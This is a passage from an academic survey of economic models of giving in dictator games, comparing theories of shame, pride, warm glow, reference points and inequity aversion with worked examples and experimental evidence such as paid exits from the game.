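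Making donations seem more admirable has a different effect. If donating is 14 points more admirable and others don't donate, the pride is worth 7, so the person donates and prefers this menu to one where keeping the money is the only option.

Saruya and Yagasaki infer what a person believes others commonly do from which menus the person chooses and what they choose from each menu. Suppose someone would donate $10 either way but prefers to have the option of donating nothing. Turning down that option makes them proud, so they must believe that donating nothing is common. An experimenter could check this inference by asking people what they think others do.

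### Judging the act of choosing

All these models combine the value of an allocation with the value of having chosen it. Ji (2024), in *A Representation of Preference over Preferences and the Act of Choosing*, isolates the value of choosing by ranking pairs (x, A), where x is the option chosen from menu A. The person who ranks the pairs can be the chooser or someone else, such as a parent who wants a child to prefer homework to television.

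Ji's main axiom, relativity, requires that, for any two menus, some choice from one is as good as some choice from the other. A person can therefore make a good choice from a bad menu or a bad choice from a good one. For example, taking $10 when the alternative is nothing shows a liking for money, but taking $20 when the alternative is $30 does not. The axiom also implies that all choices from menus with only one option are equally good, because a person with no alternative reveals nothing by choosing.

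Together with standard axioms, relativity implies the formula

V(x, A) = v(x) − v(r(A)),

where v represents what the person ideally ought to prefer and r(A) is a reference option from the menu (or from its mixtures). Ji describes two extremes. Under pure paternalism r(A) is the best option, so a person can feel guilt but never pride. Under pure libertarianism it is the worst, so they can feel pride but never guilt. If v is 8 for (6,4) and 3 for (10,0), the paternalist assigns 0 to giving and −5 to keeping the money, and the libertarian assigns 5 to giving and 0 to keeping it. Fixed weights on the best and the worst option are also possible, and produce the same kind of reference point as Hashidate's.

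The 2024 version assumes that people don't care about outcomes. Ji (2025) adds a preference over outcomes, and Ji (2026), in *A Representation of Preference over Preferences and Choices*, describes an evaluator who cares about both the outcome and what the choice reveals. A recipient could be such an evaluator, and might like a $4 gift more if the dictator could have kept everything. A ranking of allocations can't capture this difference, because the allocation is (6,4) either way.

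Evidence for such a ranking is hard to collect when the same person evaluates and chooses. An experimenter can offer someone the menu {(10,0), (6,4)} but not the experience of freely choosing (6,4) from it, because a person who has already committed to (6,4) is no longer choosing freely. Asking a third person to judge other people's choices avoids this problem, but it measures the third person's ideals, not the dictator's guilt or pride.

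## Letting the reference point depend on the choice set

Few experimenters ask people to rank menus, and most record only what people choose from a given set. The models in this section require only those choices as data. In these models, people still value allocations, but the options on offer determine a reference point that affects how much a person likes each allocation.

### Taking games

Much of the evidence behind these models comes from dictator games in which John List (2007) and Nicholas Bardsley (2008) let dictators take money from the recipient as well as give it. According to Breitmoser and Vorjohann (2022), in *Fairness-based Altruism*, fewer dictators gave anything once they could also take, though the difference was not always significant. The remaining givers gave less on average, and many dictators chose the most selfish option. Korenok and co-authors confirmed these results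 in 2014.

Two different changes in behaviour could produce this pattern. Suppose the dictator starts with $10 and the recipient with $5. One dictator gives $2 when taking is impossible and takes all $5 when it is allowed. This is consistent with WARP, because (15,0) was not available in the first case. But this dictator's preferences are not convex, because (10,5) lies between (8,7) and (15,0) and the dictator likes it less than either.

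Another dictator gives $2 in the first game and $1 in the second. Both gifts were possible in both games, so this dictator violates WARP.

The Fehr–Schmidt function allows neither change. A dictator with β above 1/2 gives $2.50 in both games, leaving each person with $7.50. A dictator with β below 1/2 gives nothing in the first game and takes everything in the second.

### The axioms of fairness-based altruism

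Breitmoser and Vorjohann model a person as having a separate ranking of allocations for each context, which consists of the available allocations and a default, such as the initial endowments.

Four axioms apply within a context. The first three require the ranking to be complete and transitive, continuous, and separable in the ordinary sense, which is the axiom Neilson rejected. The fourth, scaling invariance, requires that multiplying every payoff by the same number does not change the ranking, and it has to hold in only some contexts.

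Three more axioms connect the contexts:

- Narrow bracketing: people ignore money that everyone receives whatever they choose. If each person gets an extra $100 in every allocation, the ranking of what remains after subtracting the $100 stays the same.
- Additive compensability: a set of side payments can always make up for a change of context, and these payments add up when two changes are combined.
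- Context continuity: a small enough change of context does not reverse a strict preference.

Breitmoser and Vorjohann cite many studies that support the axioms of scaling invariance and narrow bracketing, but they know of no experiment that tests the compensability axiom.

With two people, the axioms lead to the utility function

U(x) = v(x1 − r1) + a v(x2 − r2),

where r1 and r2 are the two people's reference points and a is the weight on the recipient. The function v is a power function with an extra penalty for losses, for example the square root of a gain and minus twice the square root of a loss. It has the same S-shape as in prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 theory of risky choice, where people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point.

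Separability makes utility a sum with one term per person. Scaling invariance makes each term a power function or a logarithm, because only these keep their shape when all payoffs are multiplied by the same number. Narrow bracketing means the person measures payoffs from a reference point that moves with background income. Compensability makes the reference point a linear function of the lowest available payoffs and the default. With only two people, the proof needs a further condition, for the same reason as in Neilson's theorem.

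If the ranking were the same in every context, the first four axioms would give a weighted sum of powers of the payoffs themselves. This is the constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function that Andreoni and Miller fitted to the choices of their dictators.

A dictator with the new utility function cares how far the recipient is above or below the recipient's own reference point, not how their two payoffs compare. Separability of this kind also limits where concern for others can be observed. Martin Dufwenberg and co-authors showed in 2011 that people who care about others' consumption, or others' opportunities to consume, can still behave in competitive markets as if they were selfish. If their preferences are separable, their demand depends only on prices and their own income, so their concern for others cannot be detected from market data.

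### A take option that lowers giving

When Breitmoser and Vorjohann apply the model to dictator games, they use the initial endowments as the default. A person's reference point is the lowest payoff they could get, plus a share h of the part of their own endowment that is up for division, plus a share k of the corresponding part of the other person's endowment. They assume that h is at least k and that h + k is at most 1, so both reference points can be met.

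Let h = 0.6 and k = 0.2, and let v be the square-root function above. The dictator again starts with $10 and the recipient with $5. If the dictator can only give, the recipient is sure of $5 and only the dictator's $10 can be divided, so the recipient's reference point is 5 + 0.2 × 10 = 7. If the dictator can take everything, the recipient is sure of nothing and their reference point falls to 0.6 × 5 + 0.2 × 10 = 5. The dictator's own reference point rises from 6 to 7, because they now expect a share of the recipient's money.

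| Game | Reference points (r1, r2) | Dictator with a = 0.5 | Dictator with a = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can only give | (6, 7) | gives $2.40 | gives $2.08 |
| Can give or take | (7, 5) | gives $0.60 | takes all $5 |

The more altruistic dictator meets both reference points in each game and then gives the recipient a fifth of what is left. In the first game $2 is left, so the recipient gets $7.40. In the second game $3 is left, so the recipient gets $5.60. The dictator gives less in the second game because the recipient expects less, and this change violates WARP.

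The less altruistic dictator takes everything because the function v is S-shaped. Leaving the recipient one dollar below their reference point lowers this dictator's utility by 0.4, but going from four dollars below to five lowers it by only about 0.09. Taking a little is therefore worse than giving, while taking everything is better than both. This dictator would take the $5 even if the reference points had stayed at 6 and 7.

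The same formula implies that grants crowd out only part of a gift. Suppose the recipient starts with nothing and the experimenter moves $2 of the dictator's $10 to the recipient before the game. The dictator with a = 0.5 then gives $1.92 instead of $2.40, which offsets 24 percent of the grant. A Fehr–Schmidt dictator with β above 1/2 gives $3 instead of $5, which is complete crowding out.

### Fit to earlier experiments

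Breitmoser and Vorjohann tested the model on nine published laboratory experiments, with 83 treatments, 981 subjects and 6,578 decisions. They estimated each subject's parameters from one large experiment and used the results to predict behaviour in the others. They did this three times, starting from an ordinary dictator game, a game in which the recipient also has an endowment, and a taking game. The table shows the scores summed over the three rounds. Lower scores are better, and the fit scores include a penalty for extra parameters.

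| Model | Fit to the estimation data | Prediction of other experiments |
|---|---|---|
| CES | 5,840 | 27,404 |
| CES with warm glow and a dislike of taking | 5,355 | 28,075 |
| CES with envy and guilt | 5,454 | 27,448 |
| Fairness-based altruism | 5,036 | 26,674 |

All three extensions fit the estimation data better than plain CES, but only fairness-based altruism also predicts better overall. It predicts better than CES in all twelve combinations of estimation data and type of game predicted, significantly so in nine. Adding envy and guilt to CES improves predictions significantly in two combinations and worsens them significantly in four. That model differs from the Fehr–Schmidt function because it also contains the CES terms.

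The better predictions support reference points and S-shaped utility, but they don't show that the choice set moves the reference point. For the estimates, Breitmoser and Vorjohann simplified each reference point to h times the person's own endowment plus k times the other person's. The lowest available payoff drops out, so a take option cannot change the reference points. The dictator with a = 0.5 now gives $0.60 in both games instead of giving less when taking is allowed. The dictator with a = 0.2 still switches from giving about 12 cents to taking everything.

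The wording of the instructions also matters. Some experimenters tell subjects that there are tokens to divide, while others first assign the tokens to the two players. When Breitmoser and Vorjohann let the weights h and k shift between experiments to allow for this, the prediction score fell to 25,740. This improved the score more than adding reference points to CES did.

Subjects fall into three groups by their estimated weights h and k. Both weights are close to zero for 34 to 59 percent of subjects, depending on the experiment, and most of these people are selfish. For another 18 to 37 percent, the weights add up to less than 1, and these people give more than the recipient's reference point requires. For the remaining 23 to 45 percent, the weights add up to more than 1, so no division can satisfy both people. Breitmoser and Vorjohann describe this last group as giving under social pressure.

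### Lim's reference order

Breitmoser and Vorjohann derive a formula for the reference point. Lim's *Ordered Reference Dependent Choice* (2021) instead infers it from violations of WARP. His main axiom requires every set to contain at least one option such that, as long as it remains available, removing others never causes a violation of WARP. For finitely many options, the axiom holds if and only if the person has a fixed ranking of possible reference points, with a utility function for each, and always maximises the utility function of the highest-ranked one available.

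The dictator who switches from (10,0) to (8,2) when (5,5) becomes available can satisfy this axiom. Removing (5,5) changes the choice, so (5,5) must be the reference point of the larger set. The model then requires the dictator to pick (8,2) from {(8,2), (5,5)}, because that set still contains the reference point. Picking (5,5) instead would refute the model. Refuting it therefore takes three choices, while refuting WARP takes only two.

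In Lim's model of social preferences, the reference point is the most equal allocation in the set, meaning the one with the lowest Gini coefficient. With two people this is the gap between the payoffs divided by twice their total, so it is 0.3 for (8,2), 0.2 for (7,3) and 0 for (5,5). The person maximises

x1 + v_r(x2),

where r is the lowest Gini coefficient in the set. The lower r is, the more an extra dollar for the recipient is worth.

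For example, let v_r be 3 times the square root of the recipient's payoff when r is 0.2, and 3.5 times the square root when r is 0. From {(8,2), (7,3)}, where r is 0.2, the dictator chooses (8,2), which has a utility of 12.24, over (7,3), which has a utility of 12.20. Adding (5,5) to the set lowers r to 0. The utilities become 12.95 for (8,2), 13.06 for (7,3) and 12.83 for (5,5), so the dictator switches to (7,3).

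Lim does not say whether the equal option makes people care more about equality or about looking fair. In Lim's model, adding an equal option raises the weight on the recipient even if that option lets the dictator keep more, as when (5,5) is added to {(3,7), (2,8)}. But in Breitmoser and Vorjohann's model, the same addition lowers the recipient's minimum from 7 to 5 and tends to make the dictator less generous.

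Lim notes that taking games are not a complete test of his model, since adding less equal options does not change the weight on giving. But their results are still awkward for it. With endowments of $10 and $5, the equal split is available whether or not the dictator can take. In the model, a dictator who gains the option to take may therefore switch from giving to taking, but not from a larger gift to a smaller one. The model can then explain the fall in average gifts among those who still give only if the more generous givers become takers.

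Lim also proves that someone in his model who never violates WARP must value their own money linearly. He presents this as a strength, because it links two anomalies, WARP violations and nonlinear valuation of one's own money. But the model excludes someone who always maximises √x1 + √x2, although that person's choices never depend on unchosen options.

### Inequity aversion and shame in random choices

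People often choose differently when they face the same set twice. In *Stochastic Choice and Social Preference* (2019), Hashidate and Yoshihara use the frequencies of such choices to distinguish inequity aversion from shame. They rely on a condition called Regularity, which requires that adding an option never make an existing one more likely to be chosen. In their model, people randomize deliberately, weighing expected utility against a cost that depends on the probabilities they choose. Under inequity aversion, the cost function may vary with the set, so Regularity can fail. Under shame, it varies with the allocation but not with the set, and Regularity always holds.

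In Hashidate and Yoshihara's (2023) *Social Preferences and Deliberately Stochastic Behavior*, a person's utility depends only on their own payoff, and the cost depends on how each allocation ranks under a personal norm. That norm can be inequity-averse or can favour giving, as (x1 + 1)(x2 + 1) does. The proposed test adds (6,1) to {(4,4), (5,2)}. In their example with an inequity-averse norm, (4,4) is still far more likely to be chosen than (5,2), at 78 percent against 16. With the giving norm, (4,4) drops from 57 to 29 percent and (5,2) overtakes it at 35.

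However, the two examples also use different cost formulas, the first based on the squared probability and the second on the probability times its logarithm. If we combine the inequity-averse norm with the second formula, (4,4) falls from 56 to 22 percent and (5,2) overtakes it at 39 percent. The reversal comes from the cost formula, so it can't identify the norm.

A revised version of the paper, *Normative Ceilings and Stochastic Giving*, offers a better test. The cost now depends on the available allocation that ranks best under the norm. When that allocation improves, the person becomes less sensitive to their own payoff and spreads their choices more evenly. Hashidate and Yoshihara prove that Regularity can fail only when the added option is better under the norm than everything already in the set. When it does fail, only the less selfish of the existing options can become more likely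 to be chosen.

Suppose people choose from (10,0), (5,5) and (0,10), and also from each pair. The norm determines where a violation can occur:

| Best allocation under the norm | Added option that can cause a violation | Option that can become more likely |
|---|---|---|
| (0,10), a norm of giving | (0,10) | (5,5) |
| (5,5), an inequity-averse norm | (5,5) | (0,10) |
| (10,0), a selfish norm | (10,0) | (0,10) |

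Filiz-Ozbay and co-authors ran an experiment with these four sets in 2025 and found violations of Regularity at a rate of 42 percent. To separate the norms, one has to know which additions caused the violations, not just the overall rate. An inequity-averse norm also differs from Fehr–Schmidt inequity aversion. A person with this norm finds it harder to commit to the selfish option when the set contains a fair one, but does not dislike unequal outcomes.

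*Stochastic Expected Inequity-Averse Choice* (Hashidate and Yoshihara, 2021) shows that a taste for equal chances can also lead to violations of Regularity, using random choices based on Saito's model of equal chances and equal outcomes. In the revised paper's example, adding (0,10) to {(10,0), (5,5)} raises the probability of (10,0) from about 18 to 40 percent. Before the addition, the person could equalise expected payoffs only by choosing (5,5), but now they can also do so by mixing (10,0) and (0,10). The most selfish option gains here, which the model with a norm rules out.

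### Predicting who avoids the choice

Breitmoser and Vorjohann also use their model to explain why some people give when asked but would rather not be asked. In the ordinary $10 game, where the reference points are 6 and 2, the dictator with a = 0.5 gives $2.40 and gets a utility of 1.58. Now suppose the dictator can leave with $9 without the recipient ever hearing about the game. Breitmoser and Vorjohann assume that an uninformed recipient expects nothing, so getting nothing is not a loss. Leaving then gives the dictator a utility of √3, or 1.73, so the dictator leaves, and would do so for any amount above $8.50. If the recipient knew about the game and still expected $2, the utility of leaving would be only 0.32, and the dictator would stay.

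The axioms don't imply the assumption that the recipient's reference point depends on which option the dictator chooses, because the theorem assigns one pair of reference points to each context.

A less visible assumption concerns the constant in each context's utility function, which affects none of the choices within that context. Breitmoser and Vorjohann point out that one could, for instance, add the reference points themselves, so that a person who exactly meets a higher reference point is better off. Staying is then worth 6 + 0.5 × 2 + 1.58 = 8.58 and leaving is worth 6 + 1.73 = 7.73, so the same dictator now stays. We cannot tell from choices of how much to give which version is right.

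The other two models have the same gap. In Lim's, we can add a constant to the utility function for one reference point without changing any choice from any set. In Hashidate and Yoshihara's, we can do the same with the cost for each level of the norm. These constants affect only which set a person would rather face, so an experimenter has to observe choices between sets to measure them.

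## What each kind of choice can and cannot reveal

A menu with only one allocation leaves nothing to choose, so ranking such menus is the same as ranking sure allocations. Every menu model therefore contains an allocation model, but most menu models rule out some Fehr–Schmidt functions for it. If they allowed all of them, the two groups of theories could be combined, with α and β describing what a person wants when nobody is watching, and shame, pride and temptation describing what changes when somebody is.

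### Can the private ranking be Fehr–Schmidt?

In their 2012 paper, Dillenberger and Sadowski require the private ranking to be weakly increasing in both payoffs. Under the Fehr–Schmidt function, an extra dollar for the recipient adds β to person 1's utility when person 1 is ahead and subtracts α when person 1 is behind. The requirement therefore excludes envy (α > 0) but allows guilt (β > 0). Without envy, the function for two people becomes (1 − β)x1 + β min{x1, x2}.

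The selfishness axiom also limits guilt. Someone with a private guilt weight β of 0.6 is indifferent between {(10,5)} and {(7,7)}, since both are worth 7. But the norm (a1 + 1)(a2 + 1) assigns 66 to (10,5) and only 64 to (7,7), so it is more selfish than the private ranking, which the axiom forbids. With this norm, β can't exceed 1/2. The model therefore excludes anyone who would strictly prefer an equal split of $10 in private, even though the norm ranks that split highest.

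The axioms exclude envy, although the formula itself would allow it. For example, a person could have a private ranking with α = 1 and β = 0 and the same norm. The menu {(5,5)} is worth 5 to this person. If (5,8) is added, they choose it, because its private value plus its norm value is 2 + 54, compared with 5 + 36 for (5,5). The menu is then worth only 2. This person envies the recipient and would be ashamed to act on that envy. The theorem leaves out such people, though they surely exist.

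Saito's 2015 model excludes guilt too. Its allocations give each person a separate lottery, with uncorrelated outcomes. Mixing (10,10) half and half with (0,0) gives each person an even chance of $10, and so does mixing (10,0) half and half with (0,10). In this model the two mixtures are therefore the same object. Independence makes utility linear in mixtures, so the utilities of (10,10) and (0,0) must have the same sum as those of (10,0) and (0,10). Under the Fehr–Schmidt function, the first sum is 10 and the second is 10 − 10(α + β), so they are equal only if α + β is zero.

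Saito attributes this mainly to the independence axiom, but the argument also needs the uncorrelated lotteries. If people rank lotteries over whole allocations, a lottery in which both people win together differs from one in which one wins only when the other loses, and independence allows expected Fehr–Schmidt utility. Gul and Pesendorfer's formula then works with a full Fehr–Schmidt function as the private ranking. Suppose u has α = 1 and β = 0.6, and temptation is half the person's own payoff. From {(10,0), (5,5)} the person keeps the $10, and the menu is worth 4, so they would rather commit to (5,5), which is worth 5.

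In an appendix marked not for publication, Saito weakens independence so that it covers only mixtures with menus whose options treat all the other people alike. This restores a dislike of inequality among the others. In the extreme case, the person's concern for the others depends only on how much the worst-off of them has, so with w = 1 and linear u, (6,3,3) is worth 9 and (6,1,5) is worth 7. But this person never minds being ahead of or behind the others. The Fehr–Schmidt function, by contrast, counts differences from person 1 but ignores differences among the rest. With one recipient, the extension changes nothing.

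Hashidate says his Pareto axiom conflicts with Fehr–Schmidt preferences because guilt might lead an inequity-averse person to refuse more money for themselves. That happens only if the βi add up to more than 1. Envy is a more important source of conflict, as is the assumption, on which the axiom relies, that person 1 ranks the others' payoffs in the same way whatever person 1's own payoff is. Someone with both envy and guilt ranks the others' payoffs differently depending on their own.

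Hashidate's separate model of envy and guilt assumes strategic rationality, so it cannot represent shame or pride. It also compares expected utilities, so the only equality it captures is equality of chances. None of the models of shame, pride or temptation both derives full Fehr–Schmidt utility from axioms and adds a motive that depends on the menu. The formulas of Gul and Pesendorfer and of Evren and Minardi can describe a person with Fehr–Schmidt utility and such a motive, because they place so few restrictions on how people rank singletons.

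### An absent equal split or the best available option

A Fehr–Schmidt person compares each allocation with one in which everyone else gets the same amount as they do, even if that equal allocation is not available. From the menu {(10,0), (9,1)}, someone with β = 0.6 takes (9,1), which is worth 4.2 to them after they lose 4.8 to guilt over inequality they had no way to eliminate. The ashamed dictator from the worked example, whose private utility is 2a1, also takes (9,1) but feels no shame, because the menu offers nothing morally better.

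An experimenter can tell these two people apart by offering to replace an imposed (10,0) with an imposed (5,5). The person with guilt accepts, since utility rises from 4 to 5, and the ashamed dictator refuses. The experimenter can also offer to remove (9,1) from the menu. The person with guilt refuses, since utility would fall by 0.2, and the ashamed dictator accepts, since the menu's value would rise from 18 to 20.

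The ashamed dictator's standard changes with the menu, which matters more here than whether the standard is available. Hashidate's reference payoffs for {(10,0), (6,4)}, 8 and 2 in the earlier example, aren't on the menu either. But adding (5,5) to the menu changes those reference payoffs, while a Fehr–Schmidt person evaluates (6,4) exactly as before.

### Two people who choose alike from every menu

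Two people can always choose the allocation with the highest value of 2a1 + (a1 + 1)(a2 + 1) for different reasons. One is an altruist, and this value is how much they like each allocation. The other privately cares only about 2a1 and gives because of additive shame. They make the same choices from every menu, but a choice between menus can distinguish them. If each could choose between $9 and the $10 game without the recipient ever learning of that choice, the altruist would play the game and the other would take the $9.

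| Person | Value of the $10 game | Value of {(9,0)} | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altruist | 47 | 28 | plays and gives $4 |
| Ashamed | 11 | 18 | leaves with $9 |

The difference is that the ashamed person subtracts a term for the best available option under the norm, which is 36 in the game and 10 in the singleton. Since this term is the same for every option on a given menu, it can't affect which one the person picks.

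Many people lie between these two. Suppose a fraction θ of the term (a1 + 1)(a2 + 1) matters only when the recipient can see the choice, and the rest matters in private too. Everyone still gives $4, whatever their θ. But the game is worth 47 − 36θ, and leaving with m dollars is worth 2m + (1 − θ)(m + 1). The smallest sum for which a person would leave then reveals θ:

| θ | Smallest sum for leaving |
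|---|---|
| 0 | $15.33 |
| 0.5 | $11.40 |
| 0.75 | $8.78 |
| 1 | $5.50 |

A person who leaves for $9 must have a θ of at least 0.73. One decision to leave therefore bounds how much of the giving depends on being seen, if the experimenter has the right formula for the rest.

Published estimates of α and β may describe only how people behave in view of others. Suppose the ashamed person takes Blanco and colleagues' test for β, a choice between (20,0) and (x,x), and knows that the recipient will learn which options were available. They are indifferent at x = 6, since 40 + 21 and 12 + 49 are both 61, so the experimenter records a β of 0.7. In private, the same person would be indifferent only at x = 20, which implies a β of zero.

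Anonymity doesn't remove the problem, since the recipient still knows that somebody is choosing. To measure private parameters, an experimenter would have to let people choose between singleton menus and tell the recipients nothing. Experimenters have begun to collect choices between menus, as in *Impure motivations in social preferences*.

Choices between singletons have limits too, because they cannot separate a dislike of unequal outcomes from a dislike of causing them. Someone may feel guilty about taking (20,0) instead of (10,10) even if nobody finds out, and a β inferred from private choices would then combine both motives. Saito leaves guilt out of his 2015 model because it would already affect the private stage.

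The experimenter also has to see a choice that is supposed to be private. If people are ashamed in front of the experimenter, they will leave less often than they want to, and the estimate of θ will be too low.

A person may prefer the menu {(10,0), (6,4)} to {(6,4)} because of pride, as in Saito's model, or warm glow, as in Evren and Minardi's. To tell the two motives apart, an experimenter would have to vary whether the recipient learns of the choice from the menu, because pride requires an audience and warm glow doesn't.

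A ranking of menus shows what a person expects to choose, so Saito needs a separate assumption to connect it with what they do choose. The assumption is that if removing an option makes a menu worse, then either the person would have chosen that option or it was the most selfish one there, and its presence made giving a source of pride. Together with WARP and a continuity condition, this ensures that actual choices maximise the function that the menu ranking implies. The connection would fail for people who overestimate their own generosity.

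### What a reversed choice reveals

If shame isn't additive, choices from menus can reveal something about the norm without data on choices between menus. In Dillenberger and Sadowski's general model, the only unchosen option that matters is the one that ranks highest under the norm. Suppose a dictator picks one allocation from a set, then switches to another in that set when the experimenter adds a third that the dictator doesn't choose. The added allocation must rank above every allocation in the original set under the norm. Otherwise the highest-ranked allocation would have stayed the same, and so would the choice.

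A dictator who moves from (10,0) to (8,2) when (5,5) becomes available therefore considers (5,5) more right than either. A move from (8,2) to (10,0) would reveal the same thing. For example, let private utility be 2a1 and the norm φ be (a1 + 1)(a2 + 1), as before, and let shame be 1.1 times the square root of the shortfall from the highest available φ.

| Menu | (10,0) | (8,2) | (5,5) |
|---|---|---|---|
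| (10,0) and (8,2) | 15.6 | 16 | not available |
| (10,0), (8,2) and (5,5) | 14.5 | 12.7 | 10 |

This dictator gives $2 from the smaller menu and nothing from the larger one. Because shame rises more slowly as the shortfall grows, adding (5,5) to the menu increases the shame of giving $2 more than the shame of giving nothing. The reversal shows that the norm ranks (5,5) highest, but it doesn't show whether the norm ranks (8,2) above (10,0).

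How selfish the added option is compared with the others also helps to separate shame from warm glow. In Evren and Minardi's model, an unchosen option can reverse a choice between two others only if it is more selfish than everything else on the menu. The option (5,5) is not the most selfish, so warm glow can't explain either of these reversals. If adding (10,0) to {(8,2), (6,4)} causes the reversal, warm glow explains it easily, and shame could explain it only if the norm ranked keeping everything above sharing.

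All of this requires that choices reverse. If shame is additive, choices between allocations satisfy WARP, and the norm can be inferred only from choices between menus. If choices do reverse, what can be inferred depends on the model. In Lim's model, the switch to (8,2) would be evidence that (5,5) is the most equal option, but it wouldn't show whether the person thinks (5,5) is right.

### Which parameters are unique

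The models also differ in how fully the data determine their parameters. For each model, the table lists the conditions it weakens relative to a theory in which people rank allocations and treat all mixtures alike.

| Model | What the person ranks | Key axiom dropped or restricted | Parameters | Unique? | Data needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fehr–Schmidt | Sure allocations | Independence for averaged payoffs | αi and βi for each other person | Yes | Two indifferences per other person |
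| Equal chances and equal outcomes | Lotteries over allocations | Independence for probabilities as well | The same, and δ | Yes, except δ if there is no envy or guilt | One more indifference, with a lottery |
| Shame, general form | Menus | Strategic rationality and independence | Functions u, φ and g | No | Unseen choices between menus |
| Pride, shame and temptation | Menus of lottery allocations | Strategic rationality | w, π, σ and the function u | Yes, with u unique up to scale and a constant | Unseen choices between menus |
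| Warm glow | Menus of efficient allocations | Strategic rationality | Function U | No | Choices between menus |
| Reference point between the extremes | Menus of lottery allocations | Strategic rationality and full independence | w, u, two weights, and π and σ as functions | Yes, with exceptions | Unseen choices between menus |
| Lim's ordered reference points | Allocations, given a reference point | WARP | A utility function for each reference point | No, since each can have its own constant | Choices from overlapping sets |

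The linearity in Saito's model makes its parameters unique, but it also rules out reversals. If people have the preferences the model describes, an experimenter can therefore learn about their shame only from their choices between menus.

Unique parameter values are also less comparable across people than they seem. Saito defines what it means for one person to be more averse to shame than another only if the two have the same private ranking. Suppose three people have linear u, no pride and σ = 0.5, and each faces the menu {(10,0), (6,4)}. To avoid the choice, the person with w = 1.2 would give up 67 cents of an unseen $10, the person with w = 2.4 would give up 83 cents, and the person with w = 12 would give up 17 cents. So with the same σ, the amount rises and then falls as selfishness increases.

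The general model of shame does not determine φ and g uniquely, but every equivalent pair implies the same sum for which the dictator would leave the game. An experimenter can therefore report how many dollars a person would pay to avoid a particular choice, but not how much of that amount comes from the norm and how much from the person's sensitivity to it.

In the printed result for Hashidate's model, all the parameters are unique, including the weights that place the reference points between the extremes. This result needs an exception like the one for δ. Someone with π = 0 and σ = 0 doesn't care about reference points, so every value of the weights describes them equally well.

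### Does a giver benefit from being asked?

Under any preference over allocations, an additional option can't make a person worse off. An economist who fits α and β to gifts and uses them to evaluate a fundraising campaign has therefore assumed that the campaign doesn't hurt the donors. The ashamed person's measured β was 0.7, which implies that an unseen $10 is worth 3 and the $10 game is worth 5, as much as an unseen $16.67. The economist would conclude that being asked is worth $6.67 to this person. In fact, the person would accept $5.50 to avoid the game, so being asked is as bad for them as losing $4.50.

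The next table shows three people who all give $4. The altruist and the ashamed person play the $10 game. The proud person, with w = 1.2, π = 0.3 and no shame, chooses from {(10,0), (6,4)}. Each amount in the table is the change in an unseen $10 that would be just as good or bad for the giver.

| Giver | Being asked | The same $4 taken as a tax and passed on |
|---|---|---|
| Altruist | gain of $5.33 | gain of $5.33 |
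| Ashamed | loss of $4.50 | loss of $4.00 |
| Proud | gain of $0.53 | loss of $0.67 |

The request leaves the ashamed person worse off by more than the $4 the recipient gets, because they still feel some shame about keeping $6. In private, the proud person would also rather keep the $10 than give $4, so a choice between those two singletons doesn't distinguish them from the ashamed person, even though the proud person is glad to be asked.

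With the mixed motives described above, a person who gives $4 is worse off for being asked if θ is above 0.64 and better off if it is below. They leave for $9 only if θ is at least 0.73. A dictator with θ between 0.64 and 0.73 therefore stays but would rather not have been asked, so the number of people who pay a dollar to leave understates how many the request hurts.

These calculations treat a person's unobserved ranking of menus as the measure of their welfare. Noor and Ren would reject that measure because they see the wish to avoid a request as a temptation.

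The timing of the decision could help settle which view is right. A fundraiser could let some households refuse a visit a month ahead and others only on the day. If people refuse because of shame alone, the timing should make no difference, since they expect the same doorstep encounter either way. If avoiding the request is a temptation that is weaker when the visit is further off, fewer households should refuse a month ahead than on the day.

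## Do people avoid the choice itself? The experimental evidence

If people cared only about who ends up with how much, nobody would pay to avoid a request. Experimenters can test this by offering dictators slightly less money than they would have to divide if they leave before the recipient hears about the game.

### Why a Fehr–Schmidt dictator never pays to leave

Suppose a dictator can play the $10 game or leave with $9, in which case the recipient gets nothing and never learns of the game. Leaving gives the allocation (9,0), which is worth 9(1 − β) to a Fehr–Schmidt dictator. If this dictator plays, they give either nothing or $5, so the game is worth the larger of 10(1 − β) and 5.

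If β is below 1, 10(1 − β) is greater than 9(1 − β), so the dictator stays. Relaxing the restriction to allow β of 1 or more doesn't change this, because leaving is then worth at most 0 and the equal split is worth 5.

The same calculation gives the exit price, the smallest sum for which the dictator would leave. It is $10 for β up to 1/2 and $5/(1 − β) for higher values, which is $12.50 for β = 0.6. In the 1999 distribution, 60 percent of people have an exit price of $10 and 40 percent have $12.50.

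A dictator will not leave the game for $9 if two conditions hold. The dictator must prefer (10,0) to (9,0), and the other options in the game must not make it worse than (10,0) alone, which strategic rationality guarantees. Altruists and people with Charness–Rabin preferences satisfy both conditions, so they stay too. A dictator who leaves for $9 violates at least one of them. The violation is more likely to be of strategic rationality, and an experimenter can check this by hiding the whole game from the recipient. Shame should then disappear, so a dictator who left because of it should stay, while a dictator who prefers $9 to $10 would still leave.

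### Leaving for $9

Dana, Cain and Dawes (2006), in *What you don't know won't hurt me*, ran both versions with students at Carnegie Mellon University. Dictators first divided $10 in whole dollars, knowing that the recipient would see the instructions. Before anyone passed on the instructions, the experimenter unexpectedly offered each dictator $9 to quit the game. The recipients were in the room for other paid tasks, so they had no reason to suspect they had missed anything.

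In the private version, the recipient got any gift with a note thanking them for their time and describing the money as an additional payment. The dictators knew this when they chose.

| Game | Dictators | Average planned gift | Left with $9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient learns of the game, first study | 40 | $2.40 | 11 (28%) |
| Recipient learns of the game, second study | 21 | $2.67 | 9 (43%) |
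| Recipient never learns of the game | 24 | $1.79 | 1 (4%) |

A third of the dictators in the ordinary game left (20 of 61). In the second study, the difference in exit rates between the ordinary and private games is significant at the 1 percent level. Only one of the 24 dictators in the private game left. With so few dictators, the true rate could be as high as about 21 percent, but even that is only half the rate in that study's ordinary game. Dictators rarely give up a dollar when they gain nothing by it, so strategic rationality is the condition that fails.

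Dana and colleagues explain the exits by what dictators think the recipient expects. In their model, utility is the dictator's own payoff minus a times the distance between the gift and the expected gift. If the dictator thinks the recipient expects $5, giving m dollars, up to $5, is worth

10 − m − a(5 − m).

The Fehr–Schmidt utility of the same gift can be written as

10 − m − 2β(5 − m).

The two models are identical if a = 2β and the dictator thinks the recipient expects half, so the size of the gift can't show whether the dictator feels guilty about an unequal outcome or about disappointing the recipient. The exit option can, because a recipient who doesn't know about the game expects nothing, so leaving is worth the full 9 to a dictator who feels guilty only about disappointing the recipient.

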